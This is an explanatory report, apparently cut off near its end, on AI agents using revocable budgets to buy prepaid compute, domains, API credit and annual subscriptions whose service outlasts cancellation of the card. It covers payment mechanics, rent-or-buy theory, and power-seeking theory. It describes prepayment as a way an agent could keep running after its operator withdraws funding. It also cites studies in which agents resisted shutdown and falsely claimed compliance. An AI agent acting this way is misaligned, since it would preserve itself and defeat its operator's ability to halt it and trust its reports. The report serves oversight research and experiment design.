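# Prepaid Compute, Domains and Long Subscriptions Bought by AI Agents with Revocable Funds

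## How a budget that can be withdrawn becomes a service that cannot

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment card. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs and funds it, can normally withdraw its money at any time. But companies that sell servers, domain names and software often take payment months or years ahead. If the operator withdraws the budget after such a purchase, the agent cannot buy anything more, but what it has already bought keeps working.

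Suppose an operator asks an agent to put a small website online and gives it a virtual card that works from ten to eleven in the morning, with a limit of $150. At twenty past ten the agent finds a hosting company that charges $15 a month or $120 a year, and pays for a year. The host has the site running a minute later. At eleven the operator cancels the card, but the site stays up. Unless somebody intervenes, it will stay up until the same date next year, when the host tries to charge the card for a second year and is refused.

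Every limit on that card held. Real agent budgets have similar limits. *Create a payment session*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of an agent with $100 to spend in 60 minutes, after which the system denies "further payment requests". AWS lets the operator choose any session length between 15 and 480 minutes. The payments company Stripe sets narrower limits. In its *Enable agents to spend*, the agent receives a single-use card number for an amount and a seller that the customer has approved, and the sample card expires after twelve hours. Stripe issues single-use cards like this to Muse, Meta's personal agent. These limits control how much an agent can pay, to whom, and when, but not how long its purchase will last. An agent can use a single-use card to buy a year of hosting, which is 1,095 times as long as the longest session AWS allows.

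### What cancelling a card does

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand divides an electronic payment into four steps: the payer gives an instruction, the payer's bank checks for funds and authorises the payment, the two banks clear it, and they settle. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013), a discussion paper from the Philadelphia Fed, defines clearing as the transfer of information about a transaction and settlement as the exchange of monetary value. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *How CAS Works*, which describes how the US Treasury accepts card payments, groups the steps into two stages, with authorisation in the first and both clearing and settlement in the second.

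The state of the card matters at authorisation. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the sequence for cards that a business issues to its own staff or agents. Stripe checks that the account holds enough money, that the card is active and that the spending rules allow the purchase. It can then ask the operator's software for a decision, which must arrive within two seconds. If the software approves the purchase, Stripe sets the amount aside.

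The seller collects the money later, in a step card companies call capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, this normally happens within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Neither the spending rules nor the card's status applies at capture, and a capture on an approved authorisation always succeeds. So in the example, the host can still collect its $120 the next morning, even though the operator cancelled the card at eleven o'clock.

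The card issuer also cannot call the payment back in the meantime. Stripe's *Issuing*, a support page on reversals, states that Stripe cannot cancel a pending authorisation and that the cardholder should ask the seller to reverse it. If the seller does not collect the money, the hold expires, after seven days for most sellers, though in rare cases a seller collects after the hold has expired.

The third stage is delivery, which descriptions of payment leave out because it does not involve banks. A book is delivered within a few days, but a year of hosting takes the whole year to deliver, and the host does not need the card again until renewal. The operator's cancellation therefore affects only the renewal in this example.

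At Stripe, a card can still incur recurring charges after its printed expiry date, and the operator has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them. A cancelled card can still receive refunds, so cancelling early does not forfeit them.

### Remaining term

An operator who wants to stop a service needs to know its remaining term, which is how long the service keeps working after the operator cancels the payment credential if nobody takes any other step. A payment credential is whatever the agent pays with, such as a card, a token or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. If the service has a fixed term, the remaining term is the time from cancellation to the end date, which in the example is a year less forty minutes. A credit balance has no end date, so its remaining term is roughly the balance divided by the rate at which the agent spends it.

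The unexpired prepaid value is the total amount the agent has paid for service not yet delivered. A purchase *i* that cost *p*ᵢ for a term *T*ᵢ, with *r*ᵢ of the term left, adds *p*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ to the total, and a credit balance adds whatever remains unspent.

A spending limit in dollars is a poor guide to how long an agent's purchases will last, and the cheapest ones may well last longest. Another agent, whose card lasted longer, bought a year of hosting for $120 and a domain name for $10 three months ago. It also has $200 of credit with a model provider, which it uses at $40 a day. If the operator cancels the card today, the unexpired prepaid value is $90 plus $7.50 plus $200, or $297.50. Two thirds of that is credit that will run out in five days at the current rate. The domain makes up less than 3% of it and has nine months left.

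### Money gone or money owed

So far the agent has paid upfront. If it had instead signed up for a year and agreed to pay monthly, the operator would be in a different position.

AWS's *Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 overview* describes both arrangements for a single product. A Reserved Instance gives the buyer a lower price on rented servers in exchange for a one- or three-year commitment that the buyer cannot cancel. With "All Upfront", the buyer pays for the whole term at the start and owes no hourly charges afterward. With "No Upfront", the buyer pays nothing at the start but is contractually bound to pay every month until the term ends. "Partial Upfront" combines the two. In all three cases, AWS says elsewhere, "you pay for the entire term regardless of actual use."

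All Upfront is prepayment, so the operator has paid in full and the provider owes the service. If the operator then cancels the card, the provider has no unpaid bill for the reserved hours that would justify cutting anything off. No Upfront is a commitment to pay monthly bills for the whole term. Cancelling the card makes the next charge fail, which gives the provider grounds to suspend the service, but the operator still owes the remaining payments. On a three-year plan at $50 a month, an operator who cancels the card after the second payment blocks $1,700 of charges but still owes all of it.

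Only prepayment keeps a service running without anyone's help, whereas a commitment mainly leaves a bill. But a service billed after use may also keep running for a time after the budget is withdrawn, because the provider needs time to notice that a payment has failed and the account may have a second card on file.

AWS requires a successful billing history before it sells the No Upfront option, so a new account has to pay at least part of the price upfront.

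A Reserved Instance is a discount on the compute bill, and buying one does not start a server. If the account has no server of the matching type, the operator has paid for a discount that applies to nothing. If it does have one, the server keeps running after the reservation ends, at the ordinary hourly rate, until somebody shuts it down or the bills go unpaid.

### What an agent might buy

Most of what an agent could plausibly pay for in advance falls into four kinds of purchase. An API, in the third row, is an interface that lets one program use another, such as a language model on another company's servers.

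| Purchase | What the money buys | What ends it if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved or prepaid compute | Server time, or a lower price for it, often for one or three years | The end of the term, though a server may continue at the ordinary rate |
| Domains and hosting | A registered name, or a site that stays online, usually by the year | A failed renewal |
| API credit | A balance that pays for each call | Use of the balance, or an expiry date if the provider sets one |
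| Annual subscriptions | Twelve months' access to a piece of software | A failed renewal |

Agents can now open an account, start a paid subscription and register a domain themselves, through a scheme that Cloudflare (2026) launched with Stripe. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), a registrar's account of its own product, describes an assistant topping up a prepaid balance by card and registering a domain for a year, at $10.39 plus fees, about three seconds after the user agrees.

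The OSIR example combines two of the four kinds, a balance and a domain, and the balance matters as much as the domain. If the assistant tops up the balance by more than the purchase costs, the surplus can still pay for something else after the operator cancels the card, because that money has already left the card.

Most agent spending so far has not been on long prepaid services. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis on x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services in cryptocurrency. On one blockchain, Base, agents had made only about 1,500 such payments by mid-2025. A little over a year later the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. A ten-cent payment for a web lookup has practically no remaining term. The figures exclude card payments, which are a likelier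 way to buy a year of hosting, so they don't show how common long purchases are. The median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. An operator who plans to review a new budget at the end of the day will therefore usually be too late to stop the first purchase.

### Three switches

An operator may have up to three separate ways to stop what an agent has bought. The payment credential is the easiest to use. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets a business give each agent its own card and deactivate that card with a single command. Deactivating the card stops new purchases and renewals, as the hosting example shows.

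Anyone who can sign in to the hosting account can delete the site immediately, even if months remain on the plan. But the operator may not have the login. If the agent opened the account, the password or access key may be in the agent's files, and the account may be registered to an email address the operator has never seen.

That leaves the provider, which can suspend a service whether or not anyone has paid for it, but the operator can only ask it to. The provider takes instructions from the account holder of record, the party it recognises as its customer, and will want to know whether that is who is asking. An operator not named on the account may first have to prove a connection to it, and a bank statement showing the $120 charge may not be enough.

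Operators can easily mistake the power to withdraw a budget for the power to end a service, because revoking the payment credential is nearly enough to end a pay-as-you-go service. A server billed by the hour soon shuts down when payment stops, and someone used to that will expect the same from a prepaid server.

### Shutdown, and ordinary waste

For the shutdown of an agent, the gap matters most when the agent can run on what it bought. An operator might rely on cutting the budget as a last resort, because the agent needs a server and the server has to be paid for, but prepayment delays the effect until the term ends. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that published tests of autonomous replication, meaning an agent's ability to set up working copies of itself without human help, already include acquiring resources and deploying on computing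 hardware. A refund doesn't prove that the service has stopped because, as the paper also points out, the access key that came with a purchase can still work after the money is returned.

Few purchases would keep an agent running by themselves. A domain name provides no computing power. A prepaid server can host the agent's program, but if the program depends on a paid language model elsewhere, it is of little use once the credit for that model runs out. An agent that needs several services can operate only until the first of them runs out. In the earlier $297.50 example, an agent that needed the model credit would have five days left, even if its hosting contract lasted longer.

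The same gap costs money even when the agent behaves well. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a reader who noticed that in the companies' own demonstration video, the user asks for superseal.club and the agent gets superseal.cc. It also quotes the developer Patrick Hughes, who describes a hypothetical agent that gets stuck in a retry loop and spends $400 overnight on a $5 task. Hughes says of domains and subscriptions that "these do not unwind". Buying the wrong domain is a small mistake that anyone could make, but the registration lasts a year. An agent would make a larger mistake if it took a three-year discount on a server for a two-week project, perhaps because it was told to keep the monthly price down.

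However, limiting cost and ensuring shutdown call for different precautions. Prepayment has an advantage for an operator worried about waste, because the loss cannot exceed what the agent paid, and the card limit caps that. The same limit may not stop a commitment, since little or nothing is charged to the card on the day the agent signs. An operator worried about shutdown would rather the agent sign a commitment than prepay, because an unpaid bill, though unwelcome, gives the provider a reason to switch the service off. Paying by the hour or the month avoids most of both problems but gives up the discount.

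## Theory: why an agent would choose a long term

The obvious reason to pay for a long term is the discount. In the hosting example, a year cost $120 prepaid and $180 in monthly payments, which is reason enough for an agent told to find the cheapest host. But an agent could also prepay to keep the service running after its budget ends, and the receipt would look the same. If the agent expects to lose its funding, the first motive weakens and the second strengthens, because a long term becomes less likely to save money but more useful for keeping the service running.

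### Rent or buy

Computer scientists study the cost side of this choice as the ski rental problem. A skier can, for example, rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, but does not know how many days the skiing will last. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the total rental or the purchase price, whichever is lower (*The Transactional Conflict Problem*, 2018). A skier who must decide without knowing the number of days can follow the break-even rule, which is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth if the skiing lasts that long.

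A skier who stops within nine days has paid the least possible. The worst case is to stop at the end of the tenth day, having spent $9 on rental and $10 on skis when $10 would have been enough. If skis cost as much as *b* days' rental, the skier spends at most the price of 2*b* − 1 days' rental when *b* would have been enough, so the rule always costs less than twice the best choice in hindsight. Buying at any other time makes the worst case worse. Someone who buys on the fifth day and then stops has spent $14 on skiing that $5 of rental would have covered, and someone who buys on the fifteenth has spent $24 instead of $10. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) confirms that no other deterministic rule has a better guarantee. A skier who picks the buying day at random, favouring later days, can reduce the expected cost to about 1.58 times the optimum. But according to *Controlling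 tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025), that skier also has a fairly large chance of doing worse than with the fixed rule.

The problem is older than cloud computing. *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026) traces it to Karlin and colleagues' research on computer caches, and its name to a later paper by Karp.

If a server costs $100 a month, or $960 for twelve months in advance, then under the break-even rule an agent pays monthly nine times and buys the annual plan in the tenth month. If the operator withdraws the budget the next day, the agent has spent $1,860, which is 1.94 times the cost of buying the annual plan at the start, and almost a full year of service remains. The rule therefore limits spending to about double, but it doesn't limit how long the service outlasts the budget. An agent that follows it also makes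 its longest purchase after nine months of small, regular ones.

The comparison with skis is loose because skis do not expire after a year and a provider may offer more than two terms. *Rent, Lease or Buy* (2008) covers the case of several contracts, each with its own starting price and running rate, which is how a partly prepaid cloud reservation works. The guarantees are weaker if the buyer gets no credit for the old contract when starting a new one. For that version, the paper cites a deterministic rule whose cost is at most four times the optimum and a proof that no such rule can guarantee less than about 3.6 times.

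### When the agent can estimate the odds

The break-even rule is for a buyer who knows nothing about the future. An agent may know more, for instance that its operator reviews all budgets monthly and closes a few each time. Suppose that after each month the operator withdraws the funds with probability *h*. An agent that pays monthly makes the first payment for certain, the next with probability 1 − *h*, the one after that with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Over a year its expected cost in dollars is

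100 × (1 − (1 − *h*)¹²) / *h*.

If *h* is 2%, the agent expects to make 10.8 payments and spend $1,076, so the annual plan at $960 is cheaper. If *h* is 10%, it expects to make 7.2 payments and spend $718, so the annual plan is more expensive. The two options cost the same when *h* is a little over 4%.

These numbers are illustrative. A real operator's chance of withdrawing would change from month to month, and the agent would have to guess it. The model still shows how the break-even point depends on the discount. The table gives that point for several annual prices, compared with $100 a month.

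| Annual price | Discount | Monthly withdrawal probability at which both cost the same | Chance of withdrawal before the twelfth payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,080 | 10% | 1.9% | 19% |
| $1,000 (twelve months for the price of ten) | 17% | 3.4% | 32% |
| $960 | 20% | 4.2% | 37% |
| $800 | 33% | 7.8% | 59% |
| $600 | 50% | 13.9% | 81% |

If prepaying halves the price, an agent that cares only about expected cost should prepay even if it thinks the operator will probably revoke the funds within the year. An agent with a long remaining term may therefore have only been trying to save money through a deep discount.

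With a constant *h*, the agent also learns nothing by waiting, so it should prepay at the start or not at all, rather than rent for nine months as the break-even rule recommends. The survey *Online Financial Algorithms Competitive Analysis* (2012) has a similar result for skis: if renting for an average season costs no more than buying a pair, the skier should always rent. By the same reasoning, an agent that could buy a server outright for $960 should pay monthly whenever *h* is above 10.4%. The threshold for the annual plan is lower, at 4.2%, because the plan runs out after twelve months.

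All of this assumes that the agent is minimizing the expected total cost. The operator may well have asked for something else, such as the lowest monthly price. An agent with that instruction compares $80 with $100 and prepays, whatever the value of *h*. At *h* = 10%, the operator then pays $960 for a service it expects to fund for 7.2 months, or $134 a month, a third more than the monthly plan. An operator can avoid this by asking for the lowest expected total and telling the agent how likely the project is to end early.

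### Paying to keep running

Suppose instead that the agent acts as if it values running after the withdrawal. Prepaying secures twelve months of service. Paying monthly gives an expected 10.8 months at *h* = 2% and 7.2 at *h* = 10%, so prepaying adds 1.2 and 4.8 months respectively. As withdrawal becomes more likely, an agent that cares only about running time has more reason to prepay, while one that minimises expected total cost has less.

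Because the motives lead to opposite responses, an experimenter could in principle distinguish them. The experimenter would tell the agent that its funding is safe, then that it is at risk, and observe which way its purchases change.

In practice the discount gets in the way. Let *N* be the expected number of monthly payments, and let *v* be what a month of running after withdrawal is worth to the agent, in dollars. The agent prepays if

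100*N* + *v*(12 − *N*) > 960.

As withdrawal becomes more likely, *N* falls, and the left side rises only if *v* is more than $100, the monthly price. An agent that values those months at less than $100 behaves like a thriftier one and has less reason to prepay as *h* rises. An agent with a *v* above $100 already prepays at *h* = 0 because of the discount, so an experimenter who raised *h* would see no change and could not distinguish the agent from one told to get the lowest monthly price.

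A surcharge on long terms separates saving money from other motives for choosing one. If the annual plan costs $1,300, which is $100 more than twelve monthly payments, no agent would buy it to save money.

| What the agent is after | $960 a year, *h* = 2% | $960 a year, *h* = 10% | $1,300 a year, *h* = 2% | $1,300 a year, *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per month | Prepays | Prepays | Pays monthly | Pays monthly |
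| Lowest expected total cost | Prepays | Pays monthly | Pays monthly | Pays monthly |
| Running after withdrawal, at $150 a month | Prepays | Prepays | Pays monthly | Prepays |

Only the agent in the bottom row switches to the long term as its funding becomes less certain.

Even that result would have innocent explanations. An operator may have asked the agent to keep a public archive online for a year, in which case prepaying before the money is withdrawn is good work. The agent may also treat the money as free, because it loses nothing by paying $1,300 if it cannot keep what it does not spend and its instructions mention results but not savings. Or it may pick the annual plan out of habit, because the pricing page marks it as the best value, though then its choices should not change with *h*. A warning that the budget may be withdrawn could also reveal to the agent that it is in a test.

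An experimenter could resolve some of this ambiguity by running each trial twice, once with the server the agent runs on and once with a server for a client's website. If the agent prepays equally for both, it is probably protecting its task or being careless with money. Those explanations work less well if it pays the surcharge only for its own server.

### Why an agent might value running at all

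An agent can act as if it cares about its own survival even if nobody programmed it to. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, uses a chess robot as an example. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure. It would also seek more resources, because they make nearly any goal easier to reach.

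A year of prepaid server time is both a resource and a form of protection. An agent whose goal is to monitor prices cannot do so once its server stops, so buying time that keeps the server on serves that goal. The same is true of an agent whose goal is to play chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. His 2012 statement, quoted in full in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), makes two claims. The first is that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claims because the second does not follow from the first. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it. Gallow makes the same distinction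 in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he says that being a billionaire would be useful but becoming one takes more time than it is worth to him.

Neither example applies very well to a hosting plan. An agent that buys a year of hosting within an approved budget breaks no rule and spends no more effort than it would on a month. The usual reasons for an agent not to pursue something useful are mostly absent, so the inference from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" is easier to justify here than in the arguments about world domination that Thorstad discusses.

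### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated the informal argument mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that maximizes reward.

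They then asked what happens if someone shuffles the same rewards among the states. In one small example, the agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, so shutdown is optimal only if it gets the highest of the four rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, when an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three quarters. In an environment with many more possible states, such as the game Pac-Man, the share of reward functions for which immediate death is optimal could be tiny.

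The same work defines power as the ability to reach a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, it is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets just for being there, γ is the weight it puts on the future, and E is the average over possible reward functions. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward that state carries. A state from which the agent can choose between staying and moving to one other resting place has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

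After a withdrawal, an agent that depends entirely on its server is in the position worth 1/2 if it was on a monthly plan, and in the position worth 2/3 if it prepaid and still has two jobs it could do. Prepaying is power-seeking in this precise sense, but the comparison leaves out the price. An agent that spends the $960 gives up the other options that money could have bought.

Gallow looked for biases in a more general setting, in which an agent's desires are random and it always does what serves them best. He found no general bias toward survival or resources, but he did find biases toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that leave more options for later. If the operator could never take the budget back, the two biases would often conflict, since prepaying settles one part of the future but ties up money that could buy almost anything. When the budget is revocable, the cash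 keeps options open only as long as the operator leaves it there, while a prepaid year is less flexible but safer. Both biases therefore favour spending more strongly when the operator can withdraw the money more easily.

A result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows that whether prepaying gives an agent more power can depend on its goals. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling out one, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and raising one to a 25% chance, which leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with anything except a single disaster should rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise that one, since ruling out another would leave it with a chance of just 11%. Neither option therefore gives more power to agents in general. A paid-up server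 resembles the first option, because it removes one bad outcome, and cash resembles the second. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but warns that it may predict little unless we know something about the agent's goals or the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which an agent with a hosting budget does not have.

### Trained models are not random optimisers

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to agents that choose optimally in finite models, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but a language model that buys hosting through a web form is far from optimal.

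A model's goals are also far from random. We can learn about a particular agent by counting shuffled reward functions only if that agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled rewards, and Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. Being able to swap the two values on paper doesn't mean that his upbringing could just as easily have produced the reverse. Similarly, developers train a model on human writing and examples of good conduct rather than picking its goals at random.

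Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on the modeller's choice of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. Either telling agents about Dreamland could solve the shutdown problem, which seems too easy, or a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

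Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by extending the argument to agents that learned their goals in training. They assume that the agent later encounters states entirely different from those it trained on. Training then does little to constrain the rewards the agent attaches to the new states. This assumption is strong for shopping, since any current model has been trained on many pricing pages, but it is more plausible when an agent buys a server while expecting to lose its funding.

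An agent might also not care how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. Thornley assumes the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the probabilities of the resulting outcomes. It will then tamper whenever it prefers those outcomes, and many agents would, since they can plausibly do more good while running. The way to avoid this is to train an agent that has no preference about how long it runs. In the prepayment model, such an agent has a *v* of zero and considers only cost. It might still buy a year of hosting for the discount, so indifference to shutdown would remove only one motive for long terms.

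### What current agents do when asked to stop

Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it answered no. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models are more sensible than the theorems suggest, but a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions once it has tools.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents act in 142 scenarios where a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, pass its work to a replacement or give up access to computing power. Two language models judged what the agent said, and fixed rules checked its tool log to see whether it had done what the person needed. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to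 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of the cases counted as self-preservation, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the log showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

The rate was highest, at 69%, when agents had to decide whether to give up access or compute. This is the closest match to prepayment, because the money buys compute. But none of the scenarios involved purchases, and Zhang and colleagues designed many of them to push agents toward self-preservation, so 69% is not an estimate of how often an agent would prepay to outlast its budget. The rate also varied widely between models, which counts against any theory that applies to all capable agents alike.

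Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, and they point to a difficulty that also affects the purchasing test. Some agents justified staying on by their own fate and others by the task. Replacing deletion with a milder restriction was the only change that reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate. Four other changes, which left the threat to the agent in place, reduced the cases in which they cited the task. To learn why an agent bought a long term, an experimenter could likewise vary what happens to the agent separately from what happens to its work.

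### From a prepaid year to an agent that pays its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes where the motive to keep running could lead if an agent also had an income. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing human involvement. Such an agent must be able to work without real-time oversight, pay for itself, move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change.

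The requirement that concerns money, "resource autonomy", is that the agent must be able to acquire, manage and spend enough funds, compute credits or paid services to keep itself going "without a fixed human sponsor". Qu and colleagues express the threshold as E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where *R* is the agent's revenue over some period and *C* is its running costs over the same period, including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They think such agents are possible in the near term, but in April 2026 they saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

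An agent that prepays with its operator's money does not meet the definition, because a human sponsor paid for everything. Qu and colleagues would put it at the lowest of their four levels, an ordinary agent with tools, where "shutting down the process or revoking credentials halts operation". But if the credential is a payment card, revoking it may not halt an agent that has already prepaid. Prepayment also weakens a control they describe, in which the developer restrains several copies of an agent by withdrawing money from their shared wallet.

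Prepayment also temporarily lowers the income an agent needs to support itself. Suppose an agent needs $100 a month for its server and $60 for model calls. It would normally have to earn $160 a month. If it has already paid for a year of the server from its operator's budget, it needs to earn only $60 a month until the year is up. An agent that could never cover its full costs might be able to support itself for that year.

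A prepaid agent would still depend on its host, like an agent at the second of the four levels, which earns enough to support itself but runs in one place. Qu and colleagues note that whoever shuts down the server can disable such an agent regardless of how much money it has.

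## Experiments and incidents: how agents have behaved as buyers

To prepay for a server, an agent may need to open an account, pass an identity check and make the payment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these skills because a model would also need them to copy itself across the internet. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 20 tasks, including buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the customer checks that financial services require.

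AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 of the tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining compute, copying the model onto it and keeping it there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025.

Models did best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep access to it. But an agent may not need those later steps if its operator has already installed it on a rented server. It only has to prepay to extend the plan.

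The tasks are simplified versions of real ones. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being prompted. However, the tested models are more than a year old and the newest ones are much more capable, so 60% is probably a low estimate for them. No newer public test of buying compute appears to have replaced RepliBench.

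Agents also face fewer obstacles than they did in 2025, now that Cloudflare and Stripe let them open paid accounts directly. AISI saw this trend early, when it sorted more than 1,000 public finance tools for agents by how much they allow a model to do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools could carry out transactions as well as read data. RepliBench does not measure whether an agent would choose to buy a year of hosting, which is now less certain than whether it can.

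### What sways a shopping agent

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied agents' choices directly, using a mock online shop with eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot with two rows of four products and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of each page, randomly varying the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews so that they could measure how each affected the agent's choice.

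They summarised the results with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. Each listing *j* has a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks it is

exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers all eight listings. Price enters as a logarithm, with a coefficient of about −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a product has a small share of sales, a 1% price cut therefore raises its sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is similar to estimates for human shoppers.

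The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The price-cut figures are calculated from the published coefficients, and Allouah and colleagues reported the others directly.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut of 20% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
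| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models responded more to the shop's endorsement than to a 20% discount, the same discount as on the $960 annual plan in the earlier example. With the endorsement, a seller could raise the price by 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales.

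The surcharge test described earlier would have to remove labels such as "best value" or assign them at random. At $1,300, the annual plan costs only about 8% more than paying monthly. If a "best value" label works on agents as "Overall Pick" did, an agent could easily pay that much extra without wanting to outlast its budget.

A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of products without images. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement. An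 operator could give the same instruction, but an agent that compares prices per month will then favour the annual plan.

Real discounts on annual plans are probably large enough for agents to notice. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time, but errors were much less common at a 10% discount. Newer models also made fewer errors.

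Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and then repeated the trials. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A hosting company could presumably tune the description of its three-year plan in the same way.

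None of these numbers applies to the models people use now, and even a small update can change the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its official release.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, with agents on both sides of the sale. Assistants acting for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The customers want Mexican food or a contractor, and all the data are synthetic. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only under ideal search conditions, and did much worse as the market grew. Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

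If agents bought servers this way, a provider whose first message offered a three-year plan might make the sale before a competitor could offer a monthly one. But Bansal and colleagues did not test this, and a taco order does not commit the buyer to future payments. Their market also has no refunds, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would correct a hasty purchase.

The operator's instructions influence whether the agent buys at all. *Preference Is Not Permission*, a paper from October 2026, tests how far an agent will go from recommending a product, to putting it in a basket, to paying. In the main version of the test, the instructions tell the agent that the user wants it to complete the purchase and would rather not hear from it unless truly necessary. They add that an agent that stops at a recommendation has not completed its task. A second version omits the delegation for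 comparison. Operators write similar instructions whenever they want a job done overnight. The agent in the test can stop at any step, but it can't choose to buy the same thing for a shorter time.

### Subscriptions, and waiting for money

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) describes the nearest experiment to a software subscription, in which agents subscribed to a digital newspaper. The checkout page offered three tiers, Basic, Plus and Plus XL, and the instructions left the choice open. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Basic, the cheapest, in about four out of five of its subscriptions. GPT-4o chose Basic in 13 of its 23 subscriptions and Plus XL in 8. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Basic in 5 of 27 and Plus XL in 20, including two packages with a printed paper, the most expensive on the site.

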